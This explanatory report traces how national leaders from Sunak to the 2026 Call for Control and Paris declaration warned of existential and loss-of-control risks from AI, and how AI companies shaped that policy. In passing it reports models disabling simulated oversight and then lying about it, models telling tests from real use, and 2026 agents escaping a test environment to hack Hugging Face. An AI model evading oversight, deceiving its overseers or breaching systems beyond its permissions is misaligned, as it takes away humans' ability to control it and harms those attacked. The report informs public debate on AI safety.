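# National leaders' warnings of existential risk from AI, and the AI industry's part in safety policy

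## What is existential risk from AI, and how did it reach national leaders?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. Researchers have argued about it for decades. Since 2023, presidents and prime ministers have discussed it too, and many of their governments have sought advice from the companies that build these systems. Those companies know things about the technology that officials do not, and they stand to gain or lose a great deal from the rules officials write.

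### What the terms cover

The second half of that definition matters because people could survive and still permanently lose any say over their future. A large 2023 survey of AI researchers included this possibility when it asked for the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent among the 1,321 people who answered. The much higher mean suggests that a minority gave very high estimates.

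People in the field call such an estimate p(doom), but they don't all mean the same thing by it. Some mean literal extinction, as Axios explained in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. So two experts who both say "10 per cent" may have different events in mind. The highest figure Axios collected is 99.99 per cent, from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, gives 10 to 20 per cent but says any such number is a wild guess.

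A risk can be catastrophic without being existential. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds and counted outcomes such as a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses as catastrophic. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10 per cent chance of reaching that level between 2025 and 2030 under business as usual. The finding is alarming, but it does not forecast extinction, since a single bad hurricane can cost 100 billion dollars.

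Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments set up after their first AI summit, lists three conditions for it. A system must have the necessary abilities, such as hiding its behaviour from overseers and carrying out long plans. It must tend to use those abilities against people's wishes. And someone must have put it where it can do damage, for instance with access to an energy grid or cloud computing.

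The tendency can arise without anyone intending it. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot and ignored the coin. It had learned the wrong goal, and the researchers could not have seen the error from its success in training.

Bengio and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for scenarios with no clear path to regaining control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), has a broader wording: "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". By that wording, a company that could not reliably shut down one of its own models would count as a case of loss of control, even if it regained control the next day.

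Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write, translate and program, whereas older systems did a single job. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), 28 countries and the European Union described frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The threshold therefore changes with every release. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Few companies do, because building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

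Misuse differs from loss of control in that a person sets out to do harm and an AI system helps. The usual example is a biological weapon. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop one, according to Bengio and colleagues. Misuse could in the worst case also kill on an existential scale, but it needs different remedies from loss of control. Keeping a weapons recipe from a terrorist depends on controlling who gets access, whereas a system that resists correction is dangerous even if its owner means well.

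Discrimination and job loss fall into another category, present harms. Organisations already use AI in housing, employment and justice, and a system that rejects applicants of one race harms them now. The early evidence on jobs is mixed. National studies in Denmark and the United States found no effect on overall employment, while other research found fewer openings for young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Critics argue that talk of extinction draws research and regulation away from these harms, an argument that appears in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Bengio and colleagues covered bias, privacy and copyright in the 2025 edition of their official report but left them out of the 2026 edition, which they narrowed to risks at the frontier.

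### What experts think in 2026

Those who take the risk seriously point to laboratory tests in which some models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then produced false statements about it. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. According to the Associated Press' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that without more work on safeguards, AI agents acting as a swarm could become capable of seizing the internet within six to twelve months.

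Sceptics reply that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, told people to regard doom as "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Bengio and colleagues found that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control, but they relied on evidence published before December 2025. In September 2026, Axios cited recent cases of agents acting autonomously and maliciously. Experts still disagree about how likely and how severe the danger is, largely because they disagree about what future systems will be able to do.

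### From researchers to Downing Street

The worry is much older than the companies that now voice it. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all founding figures of computing, raised versions of it. In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell wrote that "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all", a line that Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* quotes. In March 2023 Elon Musk and many others signed an open letter asking for a pause in AI development.

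Two months later, on 24 May 2023, UK prime minister Rishi Sunak met the chief executives of three frontier developers: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei of Anthropic, according to a Reuters report published by Inquirer Technology as *UK to work with AI firms to ensure society benefits* (2023). The UK Government's official readout, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), confirms that they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats".

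The readout contains nothing more about the danger itself and doesn't identify who raised it. The government issued the text as a joint statement with the executives, so the phrase appeared in the companies' names as well as Sunak's. Most of the rest concerns working arrangements. At the Downing Street meeting, the two sides also discussed voluntary actions that the companies were considering. The executives agreed to work closely with the Foundation Model Taskforce, a government body with an initial £100 million for AI safety and capability, and to help ensure that the British approach kept up with the speed of innovation.

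Six days later all three executives signed a public warning written by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Its single 22-word sentence begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble, which said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that the short statement was intended to help open up discussion. The statement was also easy to sign because it did not ask for a law, a regulator or a delay, whereas the March letter had asked for a pause.

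The statement's signatories gave it weight. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, as well as executives from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Leaders from Meta had not signed. The list includes one former national leader, Kersti Kaljulaid, who was president of Estonia. In the release, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, named malicious use and misinformation as immediate risks and asked industry and governments to also confront the threat to human existence.

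Sunak shared the statement online and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". Others were more skeptical of a warning from people who were building the technology, and the Los Angeles Times, in *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), asked whether it was a marketing ploy. Sunak discussed the danger again in a speech that October. In November, the governments that adopted the Bletchley Declaration wrote of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", but did not use the words "extinction" or "existential".

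### Which leaders, and with what powers?

The term "national leader" covers both heads of government and heads of state. A head of government, as Sunak was, runs the executive, directs ministers and proposes laws and budgets. A head of state represents the country, and the role's powers vary a good deal. The British monarch has almost no political power in practice, while Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, leads foreign policy together with the government, which is headed by a prime minister. The president of the United States, Donald Trump, is both head of state and head of government.

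Because of this difference, Sunak could put officials and money behind his concern. Stubb can press the matter with other leaders, but he has no comparable control over a domestic budget or AI legislation.

### Who knows, and who pays?

AI companies hold many of the facts that national leaders need to assess the danger. Developers know what data they used, what safety problems arose during development and how a model performed in internal tests. They keep much of this private, sometimes for legitimate reasons such as security. Bengio and colleagues add that leading companies have internal systems more capable than the ones they offer to the public. Training costs too much for most outside scientists to replicate the work independently. Developers in the United States and China produced almost nine in ten of the notable AI models of 2024, so other governments usually have to ask foreign firms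 for information.

AI companies review even the scientific report that governments commissioned. Industry reviewers of the 2026 edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and a longer list of civil society groups also reviewed it. The writers had full discretion over the content. Consulting the companies seems sensible, because a report on frontier AI would probably contain more mistakes without input from its developers.

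But the same companies have a financial stake in the answer. A rule that requires months of extra testing delays a product, and a company that waits alone may lose customers to a less careful rival. Investors push for speed, and Axios expects stock-market listings to add to the pressure. Much of the harm from an accident would fall on people who are neither customers nor owners, which weakens companies' incentive to prevent it. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* placed the most responsibility for addressing AI risks on developers and on governance actors such as governments and regulators, so the two groups can hardly avoid dealing with each other. A government that depends on companies for information is exposed to regulatory capture, in which policy shifts away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry.

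For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that speed up AI research itself. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier developers. The company researchers may have seen more, or they may have believed in the technology because they had staked their careers on it. A prime minister who hears their employers make the same prediction has no easy way to tell whether it comes from knowledge or from interest, even if everyone is sincere.

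## What have national leaders said about the danger?

On 26 October 2023, five months after his meeting with the three chief executives, Rishi Sunak spoke at the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, and read out the extinction warning that all three had signed. Other leaders have since made statements about the danger. They differ on what it is, how likely it is, whose judgment they rely on and what to do about it, and headlines tend to omit those differences.

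### Sunak's borrowed sentence

In the government's transcript, *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), Sunak says the easy speech would have been about AI's benefits, but he starts with harms that people could do with it. He says AI could make chemical or biological weapons easier to build, and criminals could exploit it for cyber-attacks, fraud or child sexual abuse. He then warns that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases", humanity could "lose control of AI completely" through superintelligence, a future AI far more capable than people at a wide range of tasks. He attributes these warnings to reports the government had published that day, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies.

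He relied on others for the warning of extinction, quoting the Center for AI Safety's sentence in full. He credited it to "hundreds of the world's leading AI experts", without mentioning that the three chief executives were among them. A few lines later he did cite the industry, arguing that leaders had a duty to act on dangers that "so many of the biggest developers of this technology" were pointing out themselves. Part of his case for acting on the statement was therefore that frontier developers had signed it.

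Sunak hedged his warning heavily. He said that people did not need to be "losing sleep over" the risk, that he did not want to be alarmist, and that some experts thought it would never happen. He still wanted action because the consequences would be so serious if it did. People reason the same way about insurance, where a small chance of ruin can justify a premium. But the size of the premium depends on the probability, and Sunak gave none. If extinction had a one in ten chance, the £100 million he had put into a safety taskforce would look tiny. If the experts who expect it never to happen are right, the spending would have to be justified by the lesser dangers on his list, and it might well be.

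He then warned against trusting the developers he had just cited. He said that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it, that even they did not always understand what their models could become capable of, and that competition pushed them to build the best models quickest. "We should not rely on them marking their own homework", he concluded, adding that many people working on AI would agree. He also argued that only governments can properly assess risks to national security.

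These two attitudes to the companies can be consistent. A firm that warns about its own product may invite regulation, so its warning is more credible than its reassurances, which help it sell. But this reasoning holds only if the warning actually hurts the firm, and some people doubted that from the start, asking whether the extinction statement was a marketing ploy.

Sunak warned that AI might end humanity and said the industry should not check itself, but he declined to propose a law. He said Britain would choose "not to rush to regulate" as a point of principle, because his government would always have a presumption to encourage innovation. He also asked how anyone could write sensible laws "for something we don't yet fully understand". Instead, he announced an AI Safety Institute, a government body that would test new types of AI for risks ranging from bias to the most extreme. He also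 planned to propose a global panel of experts, inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to publish a report on the state of AI science.

Testing AI models before legislating has some merit. An early law might have targeted the wrong feature of the technology, and a testing body learns things that later lawmakers can use. But the government could test the models only as long as the companies chose to provide access. Sunak boasted that the companies had "already trusted the UK with privileged access to their models", but he proposed nothing that would stop them from withdrawing it.

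He also wanted the companies' business. He predicted that making Britain a leader in safe AI would attract more of the jobs and investment that the technology would bring, and he noted with pride that the leading AI companies had chosen the country for their European headquarters. In the same speech he announced a further £100 million to speed up the use of AI in treating incurable diseases, as much as he had given the taskforce, and mentioned almost a billion pounds for a supercomputer. His interest in investment doesn't make the warning insincere, but it helps explain why he quoted a sentence about extinction and yet asked so little of the people who had signed it.

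### The summer of 2026

Sunak could only describe loss of control as a possibility. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Anthropic and Meta also revealed that their models had broken into other organisations during tests. These breaches gave leaders concrete examples, and in a joint call in September a group of them cited systems "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems".

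Other warnings came between the breach and the call. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that on 8 September Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance of this at more than 10 per cent. Days later Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for AI development to slow down.

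Scientists outside the companies were also worried. UN India's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* reports that in June the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which advises the United Nations, warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users". On 21 September the panel released a brief on the loss of human control. According to Aguirre's *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), the panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling" after the Hugging Face hack.

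Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told the Norwegian outlet VG that the joint call was a response to concerns AI company representatives had expressed about increasingly capable systems. The industry had therefore supplied the incidents and much of the alarm. That doesn't make the alarm false. Outsiders can check whether another company's systems were breached, which they could not do with a forecast in 2023.

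### A call for control

Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched their initiative at UN headquarters in New York on 21 September 2026. The text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), is one page long. Its signatories write that rapid development of frontier models "poses serious risks to safety and security if not appropriately managed" and that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They do not use the words "extinction", "existential" or "catastrophic".

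Like Sunak, the signatories rely on other people's authority, citing "leading scientists and executives" who warn that development could outpace society's ability to manage the risks. But they put the incidents first and, unlike Sunak, do not say that the danger is unlikely. Their only real hedge is the clause about appropriate management, which implies that the risks can be managed.

They make three demands, each addressed to a different group:

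- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation. Qualified evaluators should get enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
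- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". It would set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds, meaning agreed levels of dangerous ability.

The signatories call on companies to adopt mandatory testing, but a company can require tests only of itself. Only a government can make them mandatory for its rivals too, and the signatories do not promise that any government will, so they commit themselves to less than their call seems to imply. Twelve of them are prime ministers or chancellors whose governments could propose such a duty at home. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, however, so a Norwegian or Irish law would reach them only when they sold their products there.

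Testing before release would also have been a poor defence against the breach that prompted the call, because the agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. More tests run in the same way would give agents more chances to escape, so the quality of the containment matters as much as the number of tests. The signatories' demand for "transparent safety protocols" might cover containment, but they do not say so.

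The proposed institution is even vaguer. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the text does not establish an agency, specify the thresholds or create a global testing regime, all of which governments would have to negotiate. The signatories also did not settle who would measure a model against a threshold, or what states could do once they had convened. Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees nuclear safety and the spread of nuclear weapons and sends inspectors into nuclear plants. "Enable verification" could mean sending inspectors into data centres or only publishing a common test.

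The signatories did not ask for a slowdown, although Amodei and Altman, the executives they cited as authorities, had called for one that same month. Governments have reasons for caution that executives do not, because a government that asks for a slower pace has to say how slow, for whom and who will check. The companies are not solely to blame for the mildness of the text, since the heads of two of them had publicly asked for more.

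### Who signed it

The launch version has 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Union, though press reports soon gave the number of countries as 22. Finland signed twice, through Stubb and its prime minister, Petteri Orpo, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed through their foreign ministers. The other eighteen signatories are national leaders in the strict sense, twelve of them heads of government and six presidents.

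Two of the presidents, William Ruto of Kenya and Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa, also run their governments, while Latvia's Edgars Rinkēvičs has much less power over domestic policy. Stubb's office as president of Finland lacks domestic authority, but Orpo, the prime minister, has it and also signed.

The United States, China, Britain and France were missing at the launch, though the signatories left the text open for others to endorse. The absence of the United States and China matters most because their companies build nearly all the leading models. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, argued for joining anyway. In a Facebook post the next day, quoted by The Straits Times, he wrote that the risks cross borders and that "effective safeguards will require international cooperation". He added that countries had to keep looking for practical ways to build common ground and involve others.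 Wong, too, mentioned both the danger and the benefits he wanted for his country.

Campaigners criticised the call on two grounds. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, argued that politicians had misidentified the problem. He said they were losing control over the companies, not over the technology. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports his view that a global agreement would take years to negotiate, while the European Union and the American government could act at once by enforcing existing European rules and laws against computer break-ins. He expected the irresponsible behaviour to end quickly if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

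Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI. He welcomed the leaders' statements but wants governments to go much further. He wants every country to license AI systems before companies build or release them, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, and ban from its market any company that fails basic safety requirements. He also wants a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.

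Spielkamp and Aguirre disagree about whether the machines themselves are the danger, but both favor penalties for the people in charge. Their complaint is hard to dismiss, because the signatories named no consequence for a company that ignores them. The institution is easier to defend. If AI agents can attack computers in any country, enforcing European law will not protect Kenya, and someone has to start the negotiation that Spielkamp expects to take years.

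### Guterres and Trump at the General Assembly

The day after the launch, world leaders began their annual speeches to the UN General Assembly. António Guterres, the outgoing secretary-general, spoke first. He is not a national leader, but his warning was sharper than what most of the assembly's members had signed. He called for the "responsible pacing" of AI, which comes closer to a slowdown than anything in the joint call. He also said that "killer robots must have no place in our future", meaning weapons that select and attack people on their own. That danger comes from states and armies as well as from runaway software.

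Guterres also wanted the United States and China to talk about AI as Washington and Moscow had talked at the height of the Cold War, according to The Standard's *Trump beats 'America first' drum at UN as allies tread carefully*. The comparison suggests that rivals can cooperate on a shared danger without trusting each other or ceasing to compete. The day before, he had welcomed the joint call and the scientific panel's brief. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that he encouraged outside experts, including those at frontier developers, to engage with the panel, so even the UN's own source of scientific advice was to draw on people from the companies.

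Guterres has used stronger language than the signatories did. Qazinform's *Trump threatens Iran, pushes ‘Super Intelligence’ and challenges UN in sweeping address* (2026) reports that he has identified runaway AI as an existential threat, alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequalities. Hardly anyone expects inequality to kill all of humanity, so by "existential" he seems to mean that something threatens the foundations of a decent world, which is a looser sense than the one AI researchers use.

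Donald Trump, speaking later the same day, rejected international control of AI. He told the assembly that the United States would not join global regulation of the technology, and he called such proposals a "globalist scheme". Financial Express' *Trump’s UN Speech* sets out his reasoning that America was the clear leader in the race and that the first country to get the technology right would win. On that view, shared limits would help the countries that are behind.

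Trump expressed caution once. He objected to the word "artificial", which he thought suggested a sham, and called the technology amazing. "But we have to be careful", he added, without naming a particular danger. He then announced that American government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

The change of name could cause confusion. Sunak and most researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a future kind of AI that people might be unable to control, while Trump applies the term to the whole technology, including systems that millions of people already use. An American official who praises super intelligence may be talking about office software, and the signatories of a treaty that mentions it could understand the term in two very different ways.

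His speech left room for some kinds of talks. Senior American and Chinese officials had met two days earlier and pledged further discussions on AI safety, and Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping on 24 September, with AI expected on the agenda. Either government can walk away from a deal between the two, and the other 190 or so UN members get no vote on it. Trump seems to have objected more to rules set by a world body than to discussing the danger.

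At the General Assembly, Macron and Stubb both pressed for stronger controls. The next day Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council.

### Leaders and companies sign together in Paris

On 9 November 2026 Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 people, in Paris and by video, including heads of state and government, researchers and the leaders of large AI companies. In a post in French afterwards, he wrote that "AI is advancing very fast" and posed "real risks to our collective security". NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) reproduces the post, which lists three priorities: better independent and public assessment of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers.

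"We have already seen it", Macron wrote of the danger, appealing to experience rather than expert authority. The summer's breaches supported this claim. His other claim, that he had obtained commitments "from everyone", was overstated. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, but Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the United States did not sign the resulting declaration. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

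Macron's office published the text as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). The Dutch government's version, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), lists nine countries and nine companies. Of those countries, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway had already backed the September call, while France, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had not been on its launch list. Stanciuc counts six countries, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and ten companies, adding the Japanese firm Sakana AI. The two lists appeared on the same day, and nothing in them explains the difference.

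Although companies signed the Paris text, it describes the danger more specifically than the September text did. The signatories want a common framework for evaluating frontier models that covers cyber-attacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The September signatories demanded human control but did not use the phrase "loss of control".

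The text is softer on obligations. In September the leaders had asked for mandatory testing before release and for evaluators with "sufficient access". In Paris the developers agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company could keep that promise without changing what it already does. The text also dropped the proposed international institution. The signatories agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be", and they pointed to an existing network of government testing bodies.

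The companies may not explain all of this. Four governments that had not been on the launch list also took part, and any of them may have objected to an institution. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). In a tougher passage of the declaration, the signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities". This commitment could matter a great deal in countries whose authorities have set demanding standards, but it has no effect where no standards exist.

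The Paris signatories improved on September in one respect. The developers promised mechanisms to shut down their models, "including during training and internal use". This directly addresses the Hugging Face case, in which the agents did their damage before any release. However, the promise covers only operations "within their control". Some companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the developer cannot shut down those copies. The signatories acknowledged the related problem that people can remove a model's safeguards after release, but they also wanted to preserve the benefits of open models for research and innovation.

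Governments also promised to offer employees and others confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation. They recognised that the law should clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. The stated reasons were to protect those affected and to give companies "legal certainty for their economic development", an aim the September signatories had not mentioned.

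The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked means of enforcement, and the signatories did not agree on any shared limits to the risk a company may take. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments, or how well they could work without the United States and China. LawZero, the safety organisation that Yoshua Bengio founded, still supported the text. Even weak commitments can be useful to someone who later wants to hold a company to them in public.

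Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, joined the Paris meeting by video and offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute, which Sunak had announced under another name three years earlier. Libnanews reports that Burnham intends to put AI at the forefront of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to advance international standards there. The G20, a forum of large economies, has an advantage over the gatherings in New York and Paris because the United States and China both belong to it. Alongside cooperation on AI's risks, Burnham's government mentioned its promise for treating cancer and dementia, the same two diseases Sunak had cited in 2023.

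### Which of these are warnings of extinction?

| Statement | Danger named | Authority credited | Hedge | Policy asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunak, October 2023 | Extinction, in a quotation; complete loss of control; weapons and crime | AI experts, developers, the government's own analysis | "Most unlikely"; no need to lose sleep | State testing, a global expert panel, no rush to regulate |
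| Joint call, September 2026 | "Serious risks to safety and security" | Recent incidents, scientists, executives | "If not appropriately managed" | Mandatory testing, common standards, exploring an international institution |
| Guterres, 2026 | Runaway AI as an existential threat; killer robots | The UN's scientific panel | Great benefits if countries share AI widely | Responsible pacing, talks between the United States and China |
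| Trump, September 2026 | None in particular | None | "We have to be careful" | No global regulation |
| Macron, November 2026 | "Real risks to our collective security" | Recent experience | AI can be progress for all | Independent assessment, shared alerts, responsible developers |
| Paris declaration, November 2026 | Loss of control, cyber-attacks, weapons of mass destruction | Work by policymakers, researchers and companies | "Where appropriate and proportionate" | Common evaluation, shutdown mechanisms, incident reports |

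Only Sunak warned of human extinction, using someone else's words. His own sentence about humanity losing control completely would also count as a warning of existential risk if he meant a permanent loss. Guterres used the word "existential" without claiming that everyone might die.

The joint call and the Paris declaration are warnings about loss of control. Loss of control could lead to extinction, and some signatories may privately fear that it will. But a text that must satisfy 22 signatories, or nine governments and nine companies, usually contains only what the most reluctant of them will accept, so the absence of the word "extinction" is poor evidence that any one leader does or doesn't fear it. Aguirre described dozens of leaders as calling for action against "catastrophic risks" from "uncontrollable AI systems", under a headline about a superintelligence race, but the September signatories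 had written about serious risks and proper management and had not mentioned superintelligence or a race.

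## How were AI companies built into the Bletchley Park summit?

Rishi Sunak hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, a week after he quoted the extinction warning at the Royal Society. His guests included the companies whose chief executives had signed that warning. Officials had talked to frontier developers while planning the summit. Developers joined ministers and academics on the first day, and ten companies joined national leaders in a much smaller session on the second. Before the summit began, trade unions and civil rights groups protested that the people AI already affects had no comparable place in it.

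### The organisers and their investments

AI developers dealt with the prime minister's own representatives from the start of formal preparations for the summit, which Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, launched in early September 2023. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) introduction, Sunak's representatives, Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford, began discussions with other countries and with leading frontier AI organisations, while Donelan held a round table for a cross-section of civil society groups.

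Clifford came from the technology business, where he ran Entrepreneur First, which invests in start-up founders. He has held shares in Faculty, a British AI company on the summit's guest list. Under the terms of a UK government appointment, which may not have been his summit role, he agreed to try to sell those shares and to stay out of public procurement decisions.

Ian Hogarth had closer ties to the frontier developers. In June 2023 the government made him chair of the Foundation Model Taskforce, later the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the three chief executives had promised in May to work with. Hogarth had founded the venture capital fund Plural, and the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* presented his "connections across the AI sector" as a qualification for the job. He reported directly to Sunak and the technology secretary. His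 taskforce was to carry out safety research before the summit, and developers had promised it early or priority access to their models.

Ian Hogarth also owned parts of companies that his taskforce would study. The UK government's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* names four investments within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. Hogarth sold his shares in the first three and arranged to receive no personal gain from Stability AI. He also sold a stake in Faculty, although officials did not think it fell within scope. All these companies except Lakera were on the summit's guest list.

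The government fixed the sale price of Hogarth's Anthropic stake at its value in June 2023, when he became chair, so he would not profit from any later rise, including one caused by the taskforce's work. He also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions about companies in which he had an interest, and to keep what he learned as chair confidential.

These terms dealt with the most obvious danger, that Hogarth would steer policy to enrich himself, but they didn't separate him from the industry. He kept his job at Plural and only had to withdraw from its decisions about companies within the taskforce's scope. Selling shares also couldn't change his friendships or his view of what mattered in AI, which were part of why the government had hired him. An official without that background might have understood the developers less well, and they might have been slower to trust that official with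 their models.

In *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), the campaign group The Citizens complained about other taskforce members' links to companies, including those of the researcher Paul Christiano, who had once worked at OpenAI. The group pointed out that officials had described a duty to manage conflicts of interest only for Hogarth, and asked how the government had chosen the others. Byline Times (2023) asked the same question, and whether public money was serving private benefit. An earlier job at a company is weaker evidence of a conflict than shares in it, but the public could not judge either without disclosure.

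### How the agenda narrowed

In August the government announced a meeting of "international governments, leading AI companies and experts in research" (reproduced in Bletchley Park, 2023). By October officials had added civil society groups to that description and settled what the guests would discuss.

Officials limited the summit to two kinds of risk, misuse and loss of control, from frontier AI and a few specialised systems with dangerous abilities. They left misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation to each country's own policies and to the work already under way in international bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe. They insisted that they only wanted to avoid duplicating that work, not to minimise these problems.

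This choice of subject largely determined who would count as an expert. Because the summit was about frontier models, it could hardly do without the few companies that build them. If it had been about software that screens job applicants, it would have needed employers, unions and discrimination lawyers, and OpenAI would have been one of many participants. Agenda-setting, or influence over which problems policymakers consider, can matter more than influence over the decision that follows.

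This choice of agenda suited the companies' expertise, but it is harder to establish whether they brought it about. Officials acknowledged that their definition of frontier AI built on definitions that "civil society and corporate actors" already used, and Sunak had discussed existential threats with the three chief executives in May. But the government published the summit's five objectives on 4 September, at the start of its formal engagement, and academics with no company to protect had been pressing the same fears on politicians.

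The government did consult more widely. In October it held four official events with the Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy, the Royal Society and techUK, the technology industry's trade association, and promised that the results would "feed directly into the summit planning". But it published the programme on 16 October, before the techUK event on 17 October and the Royal Society's on 25 October, so these came too late to change much. Members of the public could put questions to Clifford on X and to Donelan on LinkedIn.

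### Counting the guest list

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) guest list has 120 entries, divided as follows.

| Group | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Academia and civil society | 46 | 38% |
| Industry | 40 | 33% |
| Governments, not counting the British hosts | 27 | 23% |
| Multilateral organisations | 7 | 6% |

By this count companies were not the largest group, let alone a majority. But the entries are organisations, and one organisation could send several people. The government later put attendance at about 150, but it had not published the names, so outsiders could not work out how many came from companies. Street Guide's *Parliamentary Written Question* (2024) reproduces a January 2024 answer in which the minister Saqib Bhatti told a Labour MP that a more detailed list would follow, and cited data protection rules.

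The categories are also imprecise. Officials listed the AI company Cohere under industry but its research arm, Cohere for AI, under academia and civil society. They put the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funding body, in that second category too, but counted the non-profit researchers of EleutherAI as industry. The biggest firms were represented through several entries. Google and Google DeepMind each had one, as did the Frontier Model Forum, which the two had set up with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI that summer.

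Most of the 46 academic and civil society entries on the list were universities, research institutes and think tanks. Several specialise in extreme risks, including the Center for AI Safety, which had written the extinction statement, and the Future of Life Institute. The list also included critics of AI's present harms, such as the Algorithmic Justice League, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, but no trade unions.

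### The first day

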